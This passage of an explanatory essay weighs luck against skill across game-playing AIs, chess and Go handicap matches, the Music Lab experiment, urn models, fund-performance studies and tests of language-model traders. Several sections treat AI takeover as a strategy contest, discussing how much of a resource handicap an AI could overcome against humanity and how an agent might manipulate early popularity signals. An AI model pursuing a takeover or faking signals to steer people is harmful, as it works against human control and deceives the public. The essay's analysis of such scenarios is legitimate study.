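Stratego and one-on-one Generals.io are also purely competitive. In Diplomacy, by contrast, players need allies to do well, though any ally may break a promise. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know it was a program. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that its average score was more than double that of the human players, and that it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

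Self-play alone is less suited to a seven-player game like Diplomacy. An equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone when there are two players with opposed interests, but that guarantee disappears with seven. A program that has only played copies of itself may also learn habits of cooperation that people do not share. Meta therefore trained Cicero on records of human games and messages. The Stratego researchers also applied their methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and achieved the best results so far, but every teammate was a related program with the same goal.

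Cicero's success also depended less on diplomacy than its record suggests. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and humans, and found that it consistently outplayed people through its choice of moves but had limited ability to persuade or deceive them. In 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues released software that lets general language models play the full game without special training. The models mostly play one another, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would win over human allies.

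### What the programs had to practise with

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned under conditions that are rare in war, politics and business. The rules were fixed and known, every game had a clear result, and each practice game cost almost nothing to run. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, which would take one person about 9,300 years of nonstop play at half an hour a game.

This depended on fast simulators. The Generals.io simulator runs more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics processor. The agent's practice games averaged about 730 turns, so that is nearly 60,000 games a second, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its moves. Straka and colleagues checked the simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and every square matched on every turn. Nobody can check a model of a war or a national economy this thoroughly.

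A clear win signal also wasn't enough on its own. Straka and colleagues rewarded the agent only for winning, but an untrained agent moving at random almost never captures a distant general, so at first it had almost no wins to learn from. They solved this by starting the two generals two to six squares apart and increasing the distance as the agent improved. People planning real wars or election campaigns can seldom arrange easier ones to learn from first.

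MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* mentions the hope that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". An auction with known rules might be simulated this well, but a foreign government's response to a blockade probably could not. If the simulator is inaccurate, an agent may learn to exploit its errors, much as the unrestrained search in Ataraxos exploited its simulated opponent.

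Strategic skill can also come from sources other than simulators. People learn strategy from history, teachers and a few attempts of their own, and the language models that played poker had no special training for it. But those models lost to a specialised program, and none came close to a winning margin like Ataraxos's.

### Playing with fewer pieces

All these programs started on equal terms with their opponents. Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that people overestimate intelligence because they judge it in contests where everything else is equal. He suggests that a 30-second head start in the computer war game StarCraft would probably let great human players beat a superintelligence consistently. He describes taking over the world as a game in which the AI starts with a single unit and humanity's bases already cover the map. He also argues that intelligence often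 matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small prediction errors grow and sheer numbers count for more.

Stratego and Generals.io are evidence against that last claim, since programs gained large edges in both even though the games are complex and uncertain. Those results don't show what happens when one side starts with much less, but there is evidence from chess, where strong players have long handicapped themselves against weaker ones by removing some of their own pieces.

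titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, describes an experiment with Stockfish 14, a chess engine with an Elo rating of about 3,550. titotal's own rating is about 1,100, which implies a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both bishops removed, the wins and losses were about even. With only a rook removed, titotal won about one game in 50.

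titotal's method was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, the player with the extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, the lead becomes 27 to 18, or 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. This is Mauboussin's advice that the favourite should simplify the game.

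titotal concludes that some disadvantage in resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome, but does not claim to know how large it would be in a conflict with an AI. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and defections, which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side.

Critics of the experiment reply that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves that work best against almost perfect replies, so when it is losing, it tends to delay defeat instead of setting a trap that a perfect player would avoid but an amateur would fall into. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* points out that newer programs play as if against a good but fallible human, and do extremely well even when far behind in material.

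The best known of these are versions of the engine Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on a prize tournament in which Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks. Its opponents, who ranged from strong club players to an International Master (the title below grandmaster), had 90 minutes each, while Leela played at the speed of a fast game. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again missing one rook, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

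Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent overlooks something. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against Leela to playing chess while tired. In Jerusalem, nobody won with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%.

In fast games, a human now needs to be close to International Master strength (a rating of about 2,400) to break even with Leela when it plays without its queen. titotal, with a rating of 1,100, won nine out of ten games against Stockfish. Some of that difference comes from thinking time. In the rook games, slow play helped the humans by about 600 rating points. If the same were true without the queen, a player would still need to be rated about 1,800 to break even in a slow game. So the handicap an engine can overcome depends heavily on whether its designers prepared it for a weaker opponent with more pieces.

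A superhuman program can still overcome only so large a handicap, and against the best humans that limit can be quite low. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He began the deciding game about 18 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and he avoided fights and protected his territory. Even with these advantages he lost one game, and most professionals had expected him to lose the match.

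## The Music Lab experiment and early luck

A market normally runs only once, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building an online music market, known as Music Lab, and running eight copies of it at once.

### One market, eight histories

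The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it, and download it for free. A random fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

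All eight worlds had the same songs and the same starting point, and random assignment gave them similar participants. If only quality mattered, each song would get about the same share of downloads in every world. The differences between worlds therefore measure luck directly, so there is no need to infer it from persistence or the spread of ratings.

Some differences between worlds would appear by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, because each world had only about 700 participants per experiment and the average song got about 20 downloads there. To measure this noise, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves of about 700, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then calculated the average gap in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 5% of downloads in one world and 2% in another has a gap of three percentage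 points.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with about half the participants. In the first, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, a song's popularity differed more between worlds than between the two halves of the independent group. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, because popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular.

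Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to the more prominent download counts, but people may also click on a song just because it is at the top of a list. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. They found that better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Part of this scatter comes from chance in the quality measure. In the first experiment, the average song had 33 independent downloads, a number that would typically vary by about six through chance alone. The comparison between worlds avoids this problem because it doesn't use the quality measure.

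Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because social influence puts "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", not because the experts are incompetent. *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2008) gives the example of Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected before it became a huge success. However, the experiment shows this limit only for forecasts made before the first download. Someone who can see the early download counts has more information, and may not need to forecast at all if they can change those counts.

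### How early luck becomes permanent

Music Lab is an example of cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two in three chance of being red. If that draw is also red, three of the four balls are red. If the third draw is blue, red's share falls from 75% to 60%. Draws tend to change the shares less as the urn fills, and once it holds 1,000 balls, another draw moves them by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

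The share settles, but nobody could have predicted at the start where. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained two red balls, two blue balls, or one of each. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that after any number of draws, every possible mixture is equally likely. Red's final share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls this random limit the urn's "remarkable property".

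The table shows how uncertainty about the final share shrinks in an urn that happens to reach 75% red early and stay there.

| Balls in the urn | Red so far | Standard deviation of red's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29 percentage points |
| 12 | 75% | 12 percentage points |
| 100 | 75% | 4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 75% | 1.4 percentage points |

Someone who sees only one urn, steady at 75% red, could easily mistake red's early luck for evidence that it is the better colour, because red would keep winning about three quarters of the draws in every later period. In random-walk models of firms, a company's lucky gains can also carry over into later years and be mistaken for skill.

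Early luck lasts only if the feedback is strong enough. In the standard urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes what happens under other rules. If the chance depends on the square of the number, eventually every draw is the same colour. If it depends on the square root, the shares even out and the early draws stop mattering.

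Research funding provides a real example. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. Applicants just above and below the cut-off should be about equally good, so winning the first grant probably caused most of the gap.

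The same paper describes a model of about 2,900 physicists' careers, in which each publication's success is luck multiplied by a stable personal factor. This factor could be skill, but the model would work equally well if the factor reflected a physicist's education or university, which may themselves result from early luck.

### The "Talent versus Luck" simulation

Luck can also accumulate by multiplying what a person already has. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated the 40-year careers of 1,000 people who start with 10 units of capital each. Each person has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events move randomly across a map. When a lucky event reaches someone, it doubles their capital with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky event always halves it.

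At the end of one typical run, the richest fifth of the population held 80% of the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented person had less than one unit. Over 100 runs, the richest person had a talent above 0.8 only 3% of the time. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high success. They also reported that success and quality were uncorrelated in Music Lab, though Salganik and colleagues had found a positive relationship on average.

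The blog post *Talent vs Luck: A Critical Response Part 1* objects that this conclusion is "baked into the structure" of the model, and a short calculation supports the objection. Final capital is 10 × 2^(doublings − halvings), so the variance equation applies to its logarithm. In the typical run, the average person met 1.35 lucky events in a career. Someone with a talent of 0.8 would turn 1.08 of these into doublings, and someone with a talent of 0.6 would turn 0.81. Two standard deviations of extra talent therefore add about a quarter of a doubling, while a single unlucky event cancels a whole one.

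One standard deviation of talent adds 0.135 doublings, so the variance from skill is about 0.018. The variance from luck is at least 2.5, even if events strike people independently. The chosen settings therefore put the skill share r below 1% before the simulation began.

The extreme inequality also follows from the doubling rule. Someone who starts with 10 units has 2,560 after eight more doublings than halvings, and 40,960 after twelve more, which was the largest fortune in the 100 runs. *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model* (Challet, Pluchino and colleagues, 2019) studies a version with only lucky events and finds that a few very large fortunes appear even when everyone has the same talent.

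Highly talented people rarely come first partly because there are so few of them. *The Role of Luck in Life is Still Misunderstood* points out that only about 2% of the population has a talent above 0.8, so their winning 3% of the time is not a poor record. Pluchino and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times and found that the winners' talents formed a bell curve with an average of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The curve falls at high talent mainly because few people are that talented, though Pluchino and colleagues took the fall as proof that luck matters more. Dividing the curve by the number of people at each talent level shows that someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as someone with a talent of 0.6.

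Other settings give talent more weight. When Pluchino and colleagues doubled the spread of talent, the richest person in 100 runs had a talent of 0.97. When they made 80% of events lucky instead of half, the share of talented people (those above 0.7) who ended richer than they started rose from 32% to 62%. In a related model of tennis tournaments, *The Paradox of Talent* (2023) found that once talent had any influence on matches, it correlated strongly with ranking among the top 200 players. By contrast, *Talent vs Luck model* describes a re-implementation and calls the original results "rather robust" to changed assumptions, but the re-implementation kept the rule that talent gives no protection against unlucky events.

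The simulation also compares ways of distributing research money. Giving 5 units every five years to a randomly chosen quarter of the population raised the proportion of talented people who finished ahead from 32% to 68%. Giving the same money to the most successful quarter raised it to only 41%. This comparison favours random funding, because many of the most successful people would have finished ahead anyway. But it still illustrates how a funder who rewards past success may largely be rewarding past luck.

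Nobody in this model can avoid danger, look for opportunities or learn. Pluchino and colleagues advise people to meet others and try more things so that they encounter more lucky events, but their simulated people stay in one place.

Strategy mattered much more in 100,000 simulated games of the board game Risk, reported in *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (Furtado, 2020). Each of the six players in a game received one of three strategies at random. The best strategy won 52.6% of games, compared with the 33.3% expected if strategy made no difference. Even so, about 96% of winners had better dice results than their opponents. Winners can therefore be lucky almost every time in a game where strategy clearly matters. Furtado's measure probably overstates the luck, because it counts how often a player wins a comparison of dice. A player who attacks a weak position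 with a large army rolls more dice and so wins more comparisons.

### Whether an agent can make its own luck

If small early events have large effects, an agent might do better by creating them than by predicting them. People have long tried this. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions people hired to applaud in theatres and fake bidders who push up auction prices.

Salganik and Watts tested the idea in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a further Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants. They let a ranking develop from real downloads. In some worlds they then reversed the whole ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. After that, the counts grew only through real downloads.

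For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, however, so the market as a whole did not settle into the false ranking. Still, the link between a song's appeal and its popularity was weaker than it would have been without the manipulation. The false ranking also reduced the total number of downloads.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how a better option can recover and take the lead even when only a small minority have chosen it. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what they think is best, and their choices give others a reason to do the same.

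How long this takes depends on how much better the option is. Suppose each red ball in a Pólya urn is 10% more likely to be drawn than each blue one. Red will eventually fill almost the whole urn, however far behind it starts. But the number of red balls has to grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of red to blue to double. If each red ball is twice as likely to be drawn as each blue one, the number of red balls only has to grow fourfold. So a worse option's early lead can last longer than the market does if the options are close in quality, but it will fade much sooner if one is clearly better.

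Influence also has far more effect early on. In the standard urn, adding one red ball before the first draw raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn already holds 51 balls of each colour raises the expected share to only 50.5%. Even with the early ball, red ends up in the minority one time in four, but an agent that added one early red ball to each of 100 urns could expect red to win a majority in about 75 of them.

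These calculations assume that only one agent interferes. If a rival adds a blue ball at the same time, the odds are even again. Outside the laboratory, an agent would also need to find a process early and recognise that it will grow. Salganik and Watts had neither problem, because they built the market and controlled every count that people saw. The songs also could not respond to interference, whereas a government or company that discovers false signals can correct them and punish whoever sent them.

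## Investment funds and AI traders

A poker professional can look for weak opponents, but an investor who buys a share pays a price that the best-informed traders have already helped to set. Suppose a company whose shares cost $100 reports good results that make them worth $110. Traders who understand the report buy at any price below $110, which soon pushes the price to about that level. An investor who reads the same report an hour later, however carefully, pays $110 and gains nothing from reading it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, studied headlines about large US companies and found no measurable part of the price move left to capture an hour after publication.

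Küçükoğlu (2026) points out in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?* that trading costs and changing market conditions can cancel the profit from a price pattern, even one that is real and shows up clearly in the data. If a pattern predicts a rise of 0.1% and buying and selling costs 0.2%, a trader who acts on it loses money.

Prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would, and prices would stop reflecting it. Economists call this the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. It implies that skilled investors can earn some reward, though perhaps only enough to pay for their research.

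Not everyone can earn that reward, and *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) explains why with simple accounting. All investors together hold the whole market. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, so they earn the market's return before costs. The remaining investors, who pick shares, must therefore also earn the market's return as a group before costs, so one share-picker's gain over the market is another's loss. After costs, share-pickers as a group trail the market.

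### What chance alone would produce

Suppose 1,000 funds each have even odds of beating the market in any year. On average, about one of them will win ten years running without any skill. If the funds trade for 40 years, about 15 will have a ten-year winning streak at some point.

A streak is weak evidence of skill even when some managers are skilled. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 managers have a 60% chance of beating the market each year, and the rest have a 50% chance. Each skilled manager has a 0.6% chance of winning ten years in a row, so we would expect an average of 0.3 skilled managers and 0.9 unskilled ones to do so. A manager with a perfect decade is therefore about three times as likely to be unskilled as skilled.

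S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, publishes regular scorecards of active funds, which pick shares instead of tracking an index. The scorecards have long shown that over ten years or more, most US funds investing in large companies trail the index, and that few top funds stay at the top. If rankings were pure chance, only 1 in 256 top-quarter funds would stay in the top quarter for each of the next four years. A little skill would raise that figure only slightly, so low persistence is consistent with either pure luck or a little skill. Trailing the index doesn't prove a lack of skill either, because a manager who beats it by 0.5% a year before fees and charges 1% leaves investors 0.5% a year behind it.

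### Fama and French's simulated funds

Fama and French doubted that persistence tests could separate skill from luck, because a ranking based on a short period is largely noise. They compared funds' long-run results with simulations in which funds beat or trailed the benchmark only by luck.

Their measure of performance is alpha, the average return that remains after subtracting what a fund would have earned from a comparable mix of passive investments:

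fund return − safe return = alpha + b × (market return − safe return) + style terms + luck

Here b measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. The style terms cover well-known groups of shares, such as those of small companies or those that look cheap relative to the company's accounts. Without these terms, a fund that held small companies during a decade when they did well would look skilled.

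Fama and French used monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006 for 3,156 US funds. Their method, called a bootstrap, has five steps:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha and divide it by its standard error. The result, t, is high only if the alpha is large relative to the noise in that fund's returns.
2. Subtract each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. Each fund keeps its ups and downs, but its true alpha is now exactly zero.
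3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund. This matters because funds often hold similar shares and are lucky or unlucky together.
4. Estimate every fund's t again from the drawn months and rank the results.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, average the results at each rank, and compare them with the real funds.

| Position among the funds | Simulated t, no true alpha | Actual t, after fees | Actual t, before fees |
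|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, which would impress most investors, yet about 90% of the simulations produced a better result at that percentile. Fama and French conclude that most of these managers were lucky and that their true alpha after fees was negative. Only the results at the very top were good enough to suggest that a few managers could cover their costs, and investors could not tell those managers from lucky ones at the same ranks.

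Before fees, funds had more very good and very bad results than luck alone would explain, so some managers were better than the benchmark and some were worse. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before fees had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so only about one fund in six had a true alpha above 1.25%.

The typical standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, much larger than the 1.25% standard deviation of skill, even though funds stayed in the data for more than nine years on average. Skill therefore accounted for only about 12% of the variance in estimated alphas (1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²)). For skill to account for half, a fund would need a record roughly seven times as long, or about 70 years.

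How much skill a study finds depends partly on how it simulates luck. Unlike Fama and French's method, an earlier bootstrap by Kosowski and colleagues did not preserve the luck that funds share, and it seemed to show more skill. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds. After fees, the average manager did not outperform under either method. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat the luck distribution under the earlier method, and all failed under Fama and French's.

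### Where a skilled manager's profit goes

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed how investors could end up with no extra return even when managers are highly skilled. In the model, nobody knows a manager's ability at first. Investors judge it from past returns and move their money to managers who have done well. But a larger fund is harder to run profitably, because large purchases push prices up and a manager can put only so much money into their best ideas.

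Suppose one manager beats the market by 4% a year before costs and charges a 1% fee. Trading costs are 1% of the fund's value for every $1 billion it manages. At $500 million, trading costs are 0.5% and investors beat the market by 2.5% a year. These returns attract more money until the fund reaches $3 billion, where trading costs of 3% and the 1% fee use up the whole 4%. A less skilled manager, with the same fee and trading costs, beats the market by 2% and attracts money until the fund reaches $1 billion. From then on, investors in both funds can expect to match the market, so neither fund's past returns predict its future ones. The more skilled manager collects $30 million a year in fees, compared with $10 million for the other.

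Persistence in investors' returns is therefore a poor test of skill when investors can move their money to successful funds. In an earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on how money moved between funds and how long funds survived. The data were consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees.

Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. The model predicts an alpha of zero after costs, but they found that money in active funds earned about 0.8% to 1.0% a year less than comparable passive investments. The model also assumes that investors abandon unskilled managers, so large funds should include fewer terrible performers than small ones, but they did not. More recently, Farnsworth (2025) argued in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model does not correctly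 account for what happens when investment gains or losses move a fund away from its best size.

*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) estimates skill in dollars. Its measure, "value added", is a fund's return over its benchmark, before fees, multiplied by the amount of money the fund manages. Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, beat the benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years, with about $40 million. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund grew to over $10 billion, so the value he added rose from under $1 million a month to over $20 million.

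On this measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. Fund size also persists, but size alone can't explain a lasting positive result, because a manager with no skill would be expected to add zero value at any size. Berk and van Binsbergen found that a fund's current fee income was a better predictor of its future value added than its past value added was, which suggests that investors can recognise skill.

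The typical fund did worse than the average, though. CXO Advisory reports that over 1977–2011, the mean value added was $270,000 a month but the median was −$20,000. A minority of large, successful funds produced the positive average. About half of that average came from giving investors a wider spread of assets rather than from choosing shares or timing trades well, although differences in skill at choosing and timing persisted too.

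The two pairs of economists disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Fama and French compare funds with theoretical portfolios that have no costs. Berk and van Binsbergen compare them with index funds that investors could have bought, and also include funds that hold foreign shares. They find that active funds roughly matched the index funds after fees. Both studies find some skill before fees.

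Berk and Green's explanation doesn't apply to an AI trader with a small account. A manager's $3 billion fund may be too large to earn an extra return, but a language model's $10,000 account is not. If the model has an edge, the edge should show up in the account's percentage return, given enough time.

### AI models with real money

Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which the AI research lab Nof1 gives language models real money to trade. In Season 1, from 18 October to 4 November 2025, six models received $10,000 each. They traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices, could borrow up to 20 times their stake, and saw only market data. Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. The other four lost between 30.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 62.7% (GPT-5).

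Luck could easily have produced Qwen's win. If a cryptocurrency typically moves 2.5% a day and a trader borrows enough to multiply that by five, the account moves about 12.5% a day. Over 17 days, luck alone would make results vary by about 50 percentage points.

In Season 1.5, held in November and December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model had $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest. One version required strict limits on losses, and another showed the models their rivals' standings. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across its four accounts.

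If the 32 results had been independent coin tosses, six or fewer would have come out ahead only about once in 3,700 tries. But all the accounts traded the same few assets in the same two weeks, so their results probably rose and fell together. Some models' excessive trading is better evidence of a real weakness, because it costs money whatever the market does. Grok made 158 trades in the version that showed rivals' standings. Qwen made 1,418 in one test with the same instructions, after winning Season 1 with only 43.

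Other live tests had similar results. According to Sina, the research group Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two. *DeepFund* tested nine models over 24 trading days in which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that one of them made a profit. In a six-week University of Hong Kong trial, models traded currencies at live prices. A Qwen model gained nearly 10%, while the DeepSeek model, whose predecessor had come second in Alpha Arena, finished last with a 15.1% loss.

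Nof1 plans a second full season with longer contests and models of its own, but had not started it by late November 2026.

### How a backtest leaks the future

A live contest can't be repeated, and a long one takes years, so researchers often use a backtest, which replays old prices to a trader as if they were new. But a language model's training data may cover the period being replayed. If the data shows which companies boomed in 2024, the model can buy their stock in a replay of that year and appear to have foresight.

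Wang measured this directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, but it fell to 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

Mistimed news can also give a trader in a backtest information from the future. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date lets a trader read the results and then buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. With news matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the backtest showed each headline only after publication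 and made the trader wait for the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade.

Many published successes came from short tests of this kind. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes studies that tested three to eight shares over a few months. When other researchers extended such tests to 20 years and more than 100 shares, the advantages largely disappeared.

### The Tsinghua study of Chinese shares

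Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tried to remove the leak by hiding what the models were trading. The researchers, mostly from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, gave each of ten language models a simulated one million yuan to invest in the 300 large companies in China's CSI 300 index. The test covered 548 trading days, from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026.

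The models saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The software replaced each company's code with a label such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number, in the instructions and in everything the models looked up. Zhu and colleagues note that just telling a model to ignore its memories had failed in earlier research.

One model's explanations show why hiding the stock codes mattered. When the model was given the real codes, its explanations called one share a "defensive blue-chip" and cited another's jump on a particular day, though neither fact was in its data. With the codes hidden, its explanations mentioned only recent returns and volatility.

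To test the disguise, the researchers asked ten models to identify the company and date behind 200 disguised samples. Even with five guesses at the company and a week's leeway on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time. But a trading model sees more than one sample, and might recognise a dramatic event such as the index's 24% jump in autumn 2024.

Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index, while Kimi K2.6 lost 24.2%. Five of the ten models beat the index, as many as coin tosses would give on average. Zhu and colleagues divided each model's return into a part from the overall market, a part from the styles of share it favoured, and a remainder from picking particular shares.

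| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Share picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total return, partly because the total is the median of several runs and the parts are averages. Nine of the ten models lost money on share picking, and Claude Opus 4.7 roughly broke even. Qwen led because it held the right styles. The models tended to favour volatile shares that had recently risen, and all ten gained from style in this period. Choosing a style could be a skill, but one period isn't enough to tell whether the same choice would make money in the next. A conventional machine-learning program trained on older price data returned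 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen.

In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) takes these results as a sign that AI is still some way from improving share picking. But the study gave the models a hard version of the task, because they worked from past prices, which every other trader also has, and could not read company reports or news.

### Whether these samples can separate skill from luck

Even 548 trading days are too few to show that Qwen's lead over the index came from skill. Its information ratio, the average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead, was 0.48, presumably on the usual yearly scale. Over about 2.2 years, that puts the lead only 0.7 standard errors above zero. Qwen would have to keep up the same performance for about 17 years in total to reach two standard errors.

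The worst results are easier to explain without bad luck. The four models that lost the most from picking shares replaced their holdings at a rate of 73 to 101 times a year. Buying cost 0.05% and selling cost 0.15%, so replacing a whole portfolio 100 times would cost about 20% of its value. The cost may be half that if the researchers counted purchases and sales separately, but that would still be a large, predictable loss.

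Wang's benchmark, published in November 2026, used more runs and added news. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies during the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so even a very good edge of 3% a year would take about 23 years to reach two standard errors. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

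Individual trades give a larger sample. Wang compared 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The models bought companies with good news, but did no worse when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. A simple rule that followed rising trends gained 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

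The mean alpha across all the runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. This makes it very unlikely that the models shared a large edge, although it can't rule out a small one for a particular model. Most of the six models were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones had appeared by the time Wang published.

Specialised programs have done better. A reader of Klement's article points to the Medallion fund of the mathematician Jim Simons, whose algorithms "clearly worked". Its managers closed the fund to outside investors and limited its size, which in Berk and Green's model is a way to keep a high percentage return. Language models may also help with research before they succeed as traders. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that their progress in mathematics means they could plausibly help design trading strategies.

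### Competing against pooled knowledge

To beat the market reliably, a trader has to know something that the price doesn't already reflect, so being cleverer than every other trader isn't enough. One person may understand a company's factories, another its customers and a third its debts, and the price can reflect all three. Forecasting researchers use prediction-market prices as a benchmark because those prices also combine what many people know. When capable professionals hold most of the money, the paradox of skill applies as well, and much of the difference in their results comes from luck.

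An edge also weakens as traders use it. Each purchase pushes the price towards what the buyer thinks the asset is worth, and others may copy a method that works. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less accurately as more traders used such models.

The remaining edges seem to come largely from information that few others have. Berk and van Binsbergen review research that found fund managers did better when they invested in companies near them, in industries they specialised in, or where they had social connections. They also mention some evidence that performance persists in assets that few people trade. An AI trader might therefore gain more from better sources of information than from applying more intelligence to public data.

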